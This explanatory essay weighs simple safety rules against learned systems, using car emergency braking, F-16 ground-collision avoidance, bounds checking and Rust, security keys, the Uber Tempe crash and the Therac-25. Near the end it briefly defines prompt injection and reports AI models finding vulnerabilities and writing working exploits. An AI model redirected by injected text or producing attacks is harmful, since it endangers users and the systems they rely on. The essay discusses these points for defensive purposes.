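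Even with these gaps, the effect is large in absolute terms. If the 49% estimate is right, the study's cars with AEB would have hit about 226,000 vehicles if they had lacked it, instead of 115,000.

### The US braking mandate

Most carmakers fitted AEB before any law required it. In 2016, 20 of them voluntarily promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, that they would put AEB in at least 95% of their vehicles. The deadline was 2023 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds and 2026 for those up to 10,000 pounds. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have met both targets.

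The commitment required little braking, though. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph still hits the obstacle with 36% of its original kinetic energy. IIHS says many current systems do much better.

The legal standard for automatic emergency braking is far stricter. Congress ordered it in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), new cars and light trucks must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA set a deadline of September 2029 for most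 manufacturers and estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

Those 360 lives are just under 1% of the 40,901 people who died on US roads in 2023. The 360 figure is an estimate for the stricter standard, and most new cars already have some AEB, so it does not measure AEB's full effect. Still, it shows that a rule can work well against one type of crash without preventing most road deaths.

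The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car industry's trade association, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but kept the main requirements (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The association's president called the decision "disastrous" and predicted that the standard would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive. The association went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February, when the government asked for time to review the rule.

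On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking (AEB) to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that in preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline applies unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

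Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. This alliance of safety groups and insurers points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the industry had more than five years to comply. But a car that can slow by 10 mph in a parking-lot test may be far from always avoiding the car ahead at 62 mph, so the 90% figure does not resolve NHTSA's concern. Preliminary tests of 2025 models, however, do not show that carmakers would fail to meet the requirement in 2029.

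The history only partly supports the adoption claim. Carmakers put basic automatic emergency braking (AEB) in nearly all their vehicles within about a decade, without a mandate. The dispute is now about a more demanding version, which is difficult mostly because the car must see far enough ahead and in the dark. Cars with AEB do not get hit from behind more often, but that finding comes from systems that did not have to brake at 90 mph, so it can't settle the argument over false alarms.

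### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns because blood drains from the brain. *Point of Recovery*, an article by Shapiro in the US Air Force's *Airman Magazine*, describes a student who passed out during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity (8 G). His F-16 fell from more than three miles up to below 4,400 feet, and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. A computer then rolled the aircraft upright, pulled it into a 5 G climb and levelled it off. His instructor, who had been shouting over the radio for him to recover, learned of the computer's role only from the recorded flight display.

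The computer was running the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The system uses satellite positioning and altitude to predict the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is likely to crash, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 G and then returns control to the pilot.

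To wait until the last moment, the system needs to know how much height a recovery will take. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle θ and a constant speed v, with its wings level, and then pulls up at n times the force of gravity. Before it levels off, it loses a height of

$$h = \frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\theta}{n-1}$$

where g is 9.8 m/s². At 250 m/s and 5 G, this comes to about 210 metres for a 30° dive and 750 metres for a 60° dive. If the aircraft is upside down in the steeper dive and takes two seconds to roll upright, it loses another 430 metres or so before the pull-up begins. A fixed rule such as "pull up below 1,200 metres" would be about right for this dive, but would interrupt every low-level flight. By calculating the recovery for the current dive, the computer can leave the pilot alone for much longer.

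The designers set three requirements, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, fight and fly in close formation, so the system should act only when it has to.
3. **Prevent collisions.** The system must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

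Preventing collisions is the lowest priority of Auto GCAS, even though it is the reason for building the system. If a manoeuvre might save the aircraft but would also interrupt ordinary low flying, the order of priorities rules it out. Auto GCAS accepts that it will fail to prevent some crashes in order to avoid false alarms, which is the reverse of a conservative rule. The idea is simple, and pilots can tolerate it partly because the engineers made it as unconservative as they could.

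In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. From this record alone, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 pull-ups, at 95% confidence. The evidence from service is smaller but more direct. By May 2016, the system was on more than 600 F-16s and the Air Force had confirmed four saves. Investigators can attribute a save to the system from one aircraft's flight recording, so they don't have to compare aircraft with and without it, as PARTS does with cars. The Air Force expected the system to save ten lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet.

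Research on the system began in 1984, and in 1995 it saved a test pilot. Air Force squadrons did not get it until 2014. People usually attribute the delay to pilots' reluctance to let a computer take the controls, lapses in funding, or older F-16s whose computers could not run the software.

According to Shapiro, bad statistics also delayed the system. It worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme based on data about disoriented pilots flying into terrain. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, reviewed the decision. He found that the earlier analysis listed accidents without the hours flown, which made it impossible to compare accident rates. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. By his estimate,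 Auto GCAS addressed more than three quarters of deaths in fighters, and every dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft.

These explanations fit different parts of the delay. Hardware limits explain why some aircraft had to wait, and the Air Force approved the system only for F-15s and F-16s with compatible digital computers. They do not explain why the programme stopped when it had a working system. Pilot resistance would fit the high priority given to not interfering, but that requirement would make sense in a fighter even if every pilot had welcomed the system. The faulty statistics could explain the halt, and perhaps the loss of funding, but not the eleven years between Mapes's review and the system's arrival in squadrons, seven of which were spent on development and testing. Auto GCAS is therefore a strong case of late adoption, but only part of the delay is clearly due to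 people undervaluing a simple rule.

Credit for Auto GCAS has been uneven. Shapiro attributes the original idea to five computer scientists at the Air Force Research Laboratory but names none of them, while devoting much of the article to Mapes, who made the statistical case. Mark Skoog, an engineer who spent much of his career on the system, received an award for this work, and the Auto GCAS team won the 2018 Collier Trophy, a leading prize in American aviation. This recognition came decades after the research began.

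### Robots working near people

Factory robots traditionally work behind fences. If a robot shares its space with people, one option is to make it stop before anyone can reach it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for the smallest safe distance, the protective separation distance, and the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 has absorbed it. In simplified form, the distance is

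$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + s + C + Z$$

Here, v_h is the speed at which the person approaches, t_r is the robot's reaction time, and t_s is the time it then takes to stop. The robot moves at speed v_r while it reacts and travels a further distance s while it brakes. C allows for how far an arm or hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

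Suppose a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption, they cover 0.64 metres in that time. The robot covers 0.1 metres while it reacts and 0.15 while it brakes. With 0.2 metres for C and 0.1 for Z, the robot has to start reacting when the person is 1.19 metres away. At half the speed and the same deceleration, the distance falls to 0.79 metres. A robot can therefore keep working for longer if it slows down as someone approaches.

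As with RSS, the result depends on an assumption about another person's behaviour. Someone who runs at 3 m/s covers 1.2 metres before the robot stops, 0.56 metres more than the formula allows for. Under RSS, a driver who brakes too hard can be at fault, but a factory can hardly blame a worker for running or tripping, so the engineers must choose a walking speed that people rarely exceed.

Injury statistics do not isolate the effect of the separation rule. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Layne found 41 deaths. Most involved stationary robots that struck someone while running under their own power, and many of the victims were doing maintenance. The count is not adjusted for the hours people spent near robots, or broken down by whether sites used the separation rule, fences or limits on the robot's force. A low number of deaths could reflect any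 of these measures, or few people working near robots, so for now the case for the rule rests on the calculation.

### Waymo and the share that AEB delivers

The safety record that counts most against simple rules is that of Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely on learned driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by Waymo, compared the taxis with human drivers in the same cities, using data up to January 2025. Per mile, the taxis had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death (confidence interval 39% to 99%). They also had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. Waymo has since passed 200 million miles.

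AEB does little to protect pedestrians, and the PARTS figures for rear-end crashes leave out most collisions at intersections. A system that reduces all of these crashes must do more than follow a rule about the car ahead. The result doesn't show that learning alone is enough, since the taxis also have Waymo's validation layer and nobody has published their crash rate without it.

The ratio of AEB's reduction to Waymo's depends heavily on which numbers one picks, so it is an unreliable estimate of AEB's share of achievable safety.

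| AEB's reduction | Waymo's reduction | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|
| 49%, front-to-rear crashes of any severity | 85%, serious or fatal crashes of every type | 58% |
| 42%, serious or fatal front-to-rear crashes | 85%, serious or fatal crashes of every type | 49% |
| 8.5%, injury crashes with pedestrians and other non-motorists | 92%, injury crashes with pedestrians | 9% |

The 58% and 49% figures overstate AEB's share because they compare its effect on the type of crash it handles best with Waymo's effect on all types. The injury data from PARTS allow a rough correction. Among cars without the relevant systems, PARTS counted 4,680 serious or fatal front-to-rear crashes, 4,223 with pedestrians and other non-motorists, and 6,750 in which a single car left the road. If AEB prevents 41.8% of the front-to-rear crashes, 10% of those with non-motorists and none of the road departures, it prevents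 about 15% of the total. Dividing that by 85% gives a share of about 18%. Including other crashes that AEB doesn't address, such as many collisions at intersections, would lower the share further.

Even the 18% is only an illustration, because the two studies compared different cars on different roads. PARTS compared cars with AEB to cars without it. The human drivers in Waymo's comparison include people whose cars already brake automatically, so Waymo's advantage over cars without AEB may be larger than 85%, and AEB's share smaller. On the other hand, Waymo's taxis drove mostly on city streets in places with mild winters, while the cars in the PARTS data also drove on rural highways and on snow. If Waymo's advantage were smaller in those conditions, AEB's share there would be larger.

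The two datasets also count different events. PARTS counts only crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead, while Waymo's figures include crashes in which someone else hit the taxi. Human drivers often don't report minor collisions, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report them. PARTS expects similar difficulties if it adds automated vehicles to its data, because those vehicles drive only in certain areas and have different reporting thresholds.

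A fair comparison would measure crashes per mile, for the same type of crash on the same streets, among human drivers without AEB, human drivers with AEB, and Waymo. All three groups already share the roads in Waymo's cities, and carmakers have shown through PARTS that they can supply mileage for individual vehicles. Until someone combines the data, the evidence suggests that AEB has a large benefit in rear-end crashes but provides a much smaller share of the safety that the best system achieves across all serious crashes.

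## Safety records of software

PARTS had to compare cars that differed in many ways, but a software company can run the same program with and without a safety rule and directly measure how much the rule reduces performance.

### Bounds checking

Suppose a program stores five temperatures in an array, a row of equal slots in memory numbered 0 to 4. If each slot takes four bytes and the row starts at address 1000, the computer finds slot *i* at address 1000 + 4*i*, so the last slot is at 1016. If a mistake makes the program access slot 7, the computer goes to address 1028, which is outside the array and might hold part of someone's password. Reading from that address could leak the password, while writing to it could change data that controls what the program does next. Attackers sometimes take over a machine by changing such data.

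A program can prevent this by checking, before each access, that the index is between 0 and 4, and halting if it is not. As long as it checks every access and has recorded the array's length correctly, it cannot read or write anything outside the array. Java, Python, Go and Rust do this by default, but C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, traditionally do not. An attacker who can trigger the halt can take a service offline, though for a web server this is usually much better than letting an intruder in. In a flight computer, halting could be as dangerous as the error, so engineers would also need a fallback like the one in the Simplex architecture.

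Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company added the checks to its C++ standard library, which provides arrays and other ready-made parts that its programs share. Google added them to the Chrome browser in 2022. For the servers behind Search, Gmail, YouTube and Maps, engineers switched the checks on first in tests, then in a trial environment, then in a few live services and finally almost everywhere. The checks reduced performance by an average of 0.30%, so a service that kept 1,000 servers busy would need about three more.

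The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some of them over a decade old, and Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. They also disrupted an exercise in which the company's security staff attacked its systems. Segmentation faults, which occur when a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use, fell by 30% across live services. That figure is weaker evidence than the measured slowdown, because it compares the services before and after the change, with no control group. When a check halts a program, that is also a crash, but it is usually recorded as a different type, so some of the fall may reflect how crashes are classified. Google attributes the fall to the bugs its engineers fixed.

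Google runs on the order of 100,000 services. In the final tally, only five opted out of the hardening entirely, and the security team bypassed individual checks in seven places, according to Dionne, Rebert and colleagues' *Hardening the C++ Standard Library at massive scale*, quoted by Sutter (2026) in *Poll*.

### The belief that checks cost too much

Yasuda (2025) recalls in *Safety at Scale* that Google's engineers had thought bounds checking would add too much overhead for live services. Chandler Carruth, a compiler engineer who advised on the project, wrote in 2024 that he and many others had been wrong.

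The belief had some basis in research. CCured, a 2002 system that made old C programs memory-safe, had a time overhead of 1 to 2.5 times, according to course slides from the University of Virginia. But CCured protected pointers throughout a program, including those converted from one type to another, while Google's checks cover only the arrays and other structures in the standard library. CCured's overhead came from a much broader guarantee, so it was a poor reason to reject the faster library checks.

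The checks also became faster. Yasuda credits an efficient design from Apple, compilers that had improved because other languages needed bounds checks, and a technique that optimises a program using records of how it runs. Google's engineers then found one unnecessary check, and removing it cut the overhead from 0.35% to 0.30%. The belief may have been roughly right at one time and become wrong as compilers improved. Nobody at Google could know until someone measured the overhead again, and they first tried to in late 2022.

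Some programs can also slow down a lot even when the average slowdown is small. In *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance*, Davis, Pai and Palit (2026) compared 12 C programs with Rust versions. For eight of the 12, at least one Rust version was faster than the C version or took at most 10% longer. For a simple sorting program, however, the Rust version took 2.95 times as long.

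Most of that delay came from the checks' effect on the compiler. A loop that reads 1,000 slots in order normally makes 1,000 checks, and because the program might have to halt at any of them, the compiler can't rearrange the surrounding code. Davis and colleagues wrote a compiler step that checks once, before the loop starts, whether every index will fit. If so, the program runs a fast loop without the redundant checks. Otherwise it runs the original loop and halts exactly where it would have before. The sorting program then ran as fast as the C version, with the same protection.

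Apple's experience suggests that Google's result was not unique to Google. ISO C++'s *Subsetting and restricting C++ for memory safety*, a presentation by Apple's Oliver Hunt, describes how the programmers of WebKit, the Safari browser's engine, banned nearly all direct pointer arithmetic, requiring code to use checked structures instead. Within a year, the ban covered 94% of about four million lines, with a 0% reduction in overall performance.

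In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) described a compiler from the early 1960s that checked every array index. Years later, his company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks for speed. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often indexing errors occurred in live use. Hoare complained that language designers still had not learned this, and that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such precautions "would have long been against the law". In March 2026, the C++ committee finished the first version of the language with bounds checks in its standard library.

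This is strong evidence for the adoption claim. The rule was well known, added little overhead by 2022 at the latest, and was missing from most C++ programs. Engineers may still have seen its value. In *Memory Safe C/C++*, the computer scientist John Regehr lists several possible reasons they didn't use it, including unreliable tools and inertia. Another is that companies pay for slower programs immediately and for security flaws only later, so they may reject a check that would save them money overall.

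### What Rust guarantees

Bounds checks do not prevent every memory error. They do not stop a program from using memory after releasing it, when that memory may already hold something else. In Google's analysis of attacks over about a decade, out-of-bounds errors accounted for 40% of the memory-safety flaws that attackers exploited. Yasuda notes that checking for use after release while a program runs still has several times the overhead of bounds checking.

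The programming language Rust catches this second type of error before the program runs. Every piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the data, but the compiler rejects any program in which a borrowed reference could outlast the data, or in which one part could change the data while another still holds a reference to it. These rules can be stated in a few lines, but the compiler that enforces them is much longer. A compiler often can't know array indices in advance, so Rust uses ordinary bounds checks for them while the program runs.

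If Rust would have stopped nearly all the exploited memory flaws, bounds checks alone would have stopped at most about 40% as many. The true figure is probably lower, because Google's checks do not cover raw pointers. But a company can switch on the checks in old code within a couple of years, while rewriting hundreds of millions of lines in Rust would take far longer.

Rust programmers sometimes need to do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware or calling a library written in C. They mark this code "unsafe" and take responsibility for its safety. Most of the compiler's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, but a mistake there can cause harm elsewhere. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) gives an example from a Rust package that wraps a C library for secure remote logins. A program requests a list of login methods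 from the package and keeps it. When the program makes a second request, the C library releases the memory that holds the first list. If the program then prints the first list, it reads released memory, even though it contains no unsafe code. The package's programmers had not told the compiler that the second request would invalidate the first list.

### Rust in Android

Around 2019, the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. According to Google, memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. Google reports that the number of memory-safety flaws also fell, so the drop in share was not due only to an increase in other flaws.

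Vander Stoep also reports that Android had about five million lines of Rust with one known memory-safety flaw, which the team caught before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and the expected number of flaws could be as high as 5.6 (at 95% confidence), or 1.1 per million lines. Even that would be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++, so chance does not explain the difference.

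The age of the code could distort the comparison in two ways. Flaws are most common in new code, because people gradually find and fix them. Google estimates that new code has 3.4 to 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. This makes Rust look worse, since Android's Rust code is newer. But the Rust figure counts only known flaws, and people have had less time to find those in new code, which could make Rust look better.

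The second effect is too small to matter much. Google's higher estimate corresponds to an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, so the fraction of flaws that people find within *t* years is

$$1 - e^{-t/2.5}$$

If the average line of Rust were only one year old, people would have found about 33% of its flaws. The true rate would then be three times the known rate, but still hundreds of times lower than C's. It would be higher if people search Rust code less thoroughly than C code, as they may if they already trust it.

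Google is also evaluating its own decision to use Rust, and its engineers chose which parts of Android to write in it. If they chose easier parts, Rust would look better than it is. The same problem affects the finding that they withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. *Grading on a Curve*, a study by Tracey and Goldberg from the University of Waterloo in Canada, avoids much of this problem by examining parts of the Firefox browser that Mozilla had replaced with Rust versions designed to do the same job. First-time contributors to the Rust versions were about 70 times less likely to introduce a vulnerability than first-time contributors to the C++ versions. The study covers eight components and all types of vulnerability, so we can't compare the 70 directly with Google's 1,000, but it is independent evidence of a large benefit.

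Momeu and Sen's results suggest that some Rust code has more flaws than are known. They had AI agents audit 19 widely used packages, most of which wrap C or C++ libraries. The agents found 213 bugs that could break Rust's memory guarantees, at a median cost of under $50 per audit. This does not contradict Android's figures, because one would expect more bugs in these packages and the count includes functions that no existing program misuses. It shows that much of Rust's remaining risk is in code that connects it to older languages.

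Vulnerability counts can also mislead in the case of the Linux kernel. In December 2025 the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh, 2025) announced the first officially catalogued vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code, alongside 159 in its C code on the same day. But *XRust* (2026) counted only 50,703 lines of Rust in the kernel in September 2026, against tens of millions of lines of C. If Rust had as many vulnerabilities per line as C, it would have accounted for less than one of that day's 160. The Rust flaw, which involved an unsafe operation, could only cause a crash, and that limited effect is better evidence for Rust than the ratio of counts.

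### Security keys and phishing detectors

Defences against phishing include both learned systems and simple rules, so the two can be compared. In a phishing attack, the attacker sends a link to a fake login page and collects the password the victim types in. One defence is a learned classifier that examines the address and content of each page and warns about any that look fake. Another is a security key, a small device that takes part in the login and follows a simple rule of responding only to the true site.

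When someone registers a security key with example.com, the key creates a secret that works only for that address and gives the site a matching public code. At each login, the site sends a random message for the key to sign. The browser tells the key which site the user is on, and the key signs only with the secret for that site. On examp1e.com, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, the key has no secret to use, so the user is protected even without noticing the difference. A code sent by text message does not protect the user this way, because the victim can type it into the fake page and the attacker can pass it on to the real site within seconds.

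A detector can only estimate whether a page is fake. Suppose one page visit in 10,000 is to a fake page, and the detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags one genuine page in 1,000. Over ten million visits, it would catch 950 fakes, miss 50 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. More than nine out of ten warnings would be wrong, and users would learn to ignore them. Requiring stronger evidence for each warning would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more fakes. Attackers can also keep changing a page until the detector no longer flags it.

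Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. Google researchers reported in 2019 that text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, and that nobody who relied only on security keys fell victim during their investigation.

In 2022 attackers sent fake login links to employees of the internet company Cloudflare. Three employees typed in their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because Cloudflare also required a security key. A very similar attack at around the same time succeeded against Twilio, another technology company. The two companies differed in other ways too, but at Cloudflare the key requirement kept the attackers out even after employees were fooled, as it is meant to.

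None of these figures comes from a trial that gave keys to some users and a detector to others, so they do not measure the share of achievable safety that each provides. Keys also require more effort, because each site has to support them and users have to register them and keep a spare. A detector protects everyone who uses the browser, including people about to type a card number into a fake shop, where a key would not help.

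Keys do not protect the user after login, when the site gives the browser a session token. This piece of data keeps the user logged in, and malicious software on the computer can copy it. An attacker can also phone a help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a key, and ask for a new one. Cloudflare's attackers had prepared for a stronger defence, since their page also tried to install remote-access software on the victim's computer.

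Sutter argues that attackers move to such methods as software becomes harder to exploit. He cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike in which 79% of detected intrusions involved no malicious software and voice phishing grew by 442% between the first and second halves of 2024. The figures fit his explanation but do not prove it, since deceiving people may simply have become cheaper or more profitable.

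### Logic errors and AI attackers

A program can be completely memory-safe and still do the wrong thing. When Mozilla's programmers rewrote Firefox's page-styling code in Rust, they left out a check that stopped websites from finding out which pages a user had visited. Mozilla's *Implications of Rewriting a Browser Component in Rust* (2019) explains that an automated test should have caught the mistake, but the team had temporarily switched off the mechanism the test relied on. Rust's compiler could not detect the mistake because nothing in the code marked browsing history as private. Memory safety also does not stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in the material an AI agent reads in order to redirect the agent.

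Some of these errors can have simple rules of their own. *Safe Coding* (2025) treats code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as a command, as the same kind of problem as a memory error. In both, a common operation is safe only under conditions that programmers have to remember. The remedy is to design the operation so that its safety does not depend on their memory.

AI has made it much cheaper to find and exploit the flaws that remain. Momeu and Sen note that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for many of them. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gave agents a series of attack-writing challenges. The agents used models that are now about a year old, and solved most of the challenges in less than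 an hour, at about $30 a run.

This makes removing a whole class of flaws more valuable than reducing their number. Suppose an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and exploiting each flaw in a program. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

| Flaws in the program | 1% chance per flaw | 10% chance per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 39% | Over 99% |
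| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If each of the 100 flaws gives the attacker a 1% chance of success, fixing half of them cuts the overall chance from 63% to 39%. If AI raises the chance per flaw to 10%, fixing half makes almost no difference, and the attacker is still likely to succeed even after 90 are fixed. Real programs always have some flaws, but a rule can nearly eliminate one kind.

Defenders can use the same tools and may find the flaws first. Momeu and Sen had reported 78 of their agents' findings, and the packages' maintainers had already fixed 24. Their agents are part of a system for converting C programs to Rust, so AI may also make the rule itself easier to adopt. But searching for flaws cannot show that none are left. In repeated audits of one package, Momeu and Sen's agents found 51 previously unknown defects, 15 of which appeared in only one audit.

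## What accident investigations found

Crash rates and bug counts measure how often harm happens, but they rarely show why a safeguard was missing or failed. Investigators look for those reasons by reconstructing single accidents from recordings, company documents and interviews. In two well-known cases, they found that engineers had switched off or left out a simple safeguard that would probably have saved lives, while in two others a simple rule caused the harm.

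### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's sensors and software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

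The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Uber's software sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from the class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
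| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

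The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible.

A simple rule then made things worse. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software waited one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. Other vehicles had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months, so it was reasonable to worry about sudden stops, although NTSB does not report whether sudden braking caused any of those crashes.

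After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The pause relied on the operator watching the road. The NTSB points out that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and this operator had looked down for about a third of the drive. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn.

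Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, ignoring any brake delay, because the braking would have built up too slowly. Uber later allowed braking to build up faster, at up to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

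The Volvo had automatic emergency braking (AEB) that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with AEB on, in 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The main difference from Uber's software was that AEB then braked hard, which in the 17 successful cases gave her time to walk out of the car's path.

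Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was meant to work. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a physical test at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The two tests make it likely that AEB would have prevented this death. They are weak evidence about pedestrian crashes in general, since AEB prevents only about 9% of them on real roads.

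Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching AEB off. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake. These problems were real but solvable. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it kept Volvo's AEB on, having moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system would take priority.

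Nothing in the investigation suggests that anyone at Uber looked down on AEB for being simple, although those nine months do raise the question of why Uber had not made the effort earlier. The self-driving division had no safety department, rarely checked the videos of its operators and often skipped its own drug tests. These failures have nothing to do with whether a safeguard is simple or sophisticated, and Uber might well have left AEB off for the same reasons. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that switching off AEB without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

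The case therefore supports the effectiveness claim and, more weakly, the adoption claim, but not an explanation based on prestige. It also doesn't cleanly compare a learned system with a rule, because programmers had chosen to discard the earlier positions and to add the pause. Better software would also have helped, though AEB had the advantage of already being in the car. When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time.

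### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented the machine from running in a dangerous state. An interlock enforces a very simple safety rule, which is that the beam stays off unless the parts are in the right position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not copy all of these safeguards into the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

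In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets. Because of a programming error, the software checked for changes only during the first part of that time, so it could miss a fast typist's correction. One part of the machine was then set for electrons and another for X-rays.

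When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. The display also indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the intended dose, concentrated on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same error gave a second patient at the hospital a fatal overdose.

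The hospital's physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce the malfunction. A physicist at the University of Chicago then found the same error in the Therac-20's software. For years, his machine had blown fuses whenever new students practised on it, sometimes three times a week. The students made many typing mistakes, but the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on.

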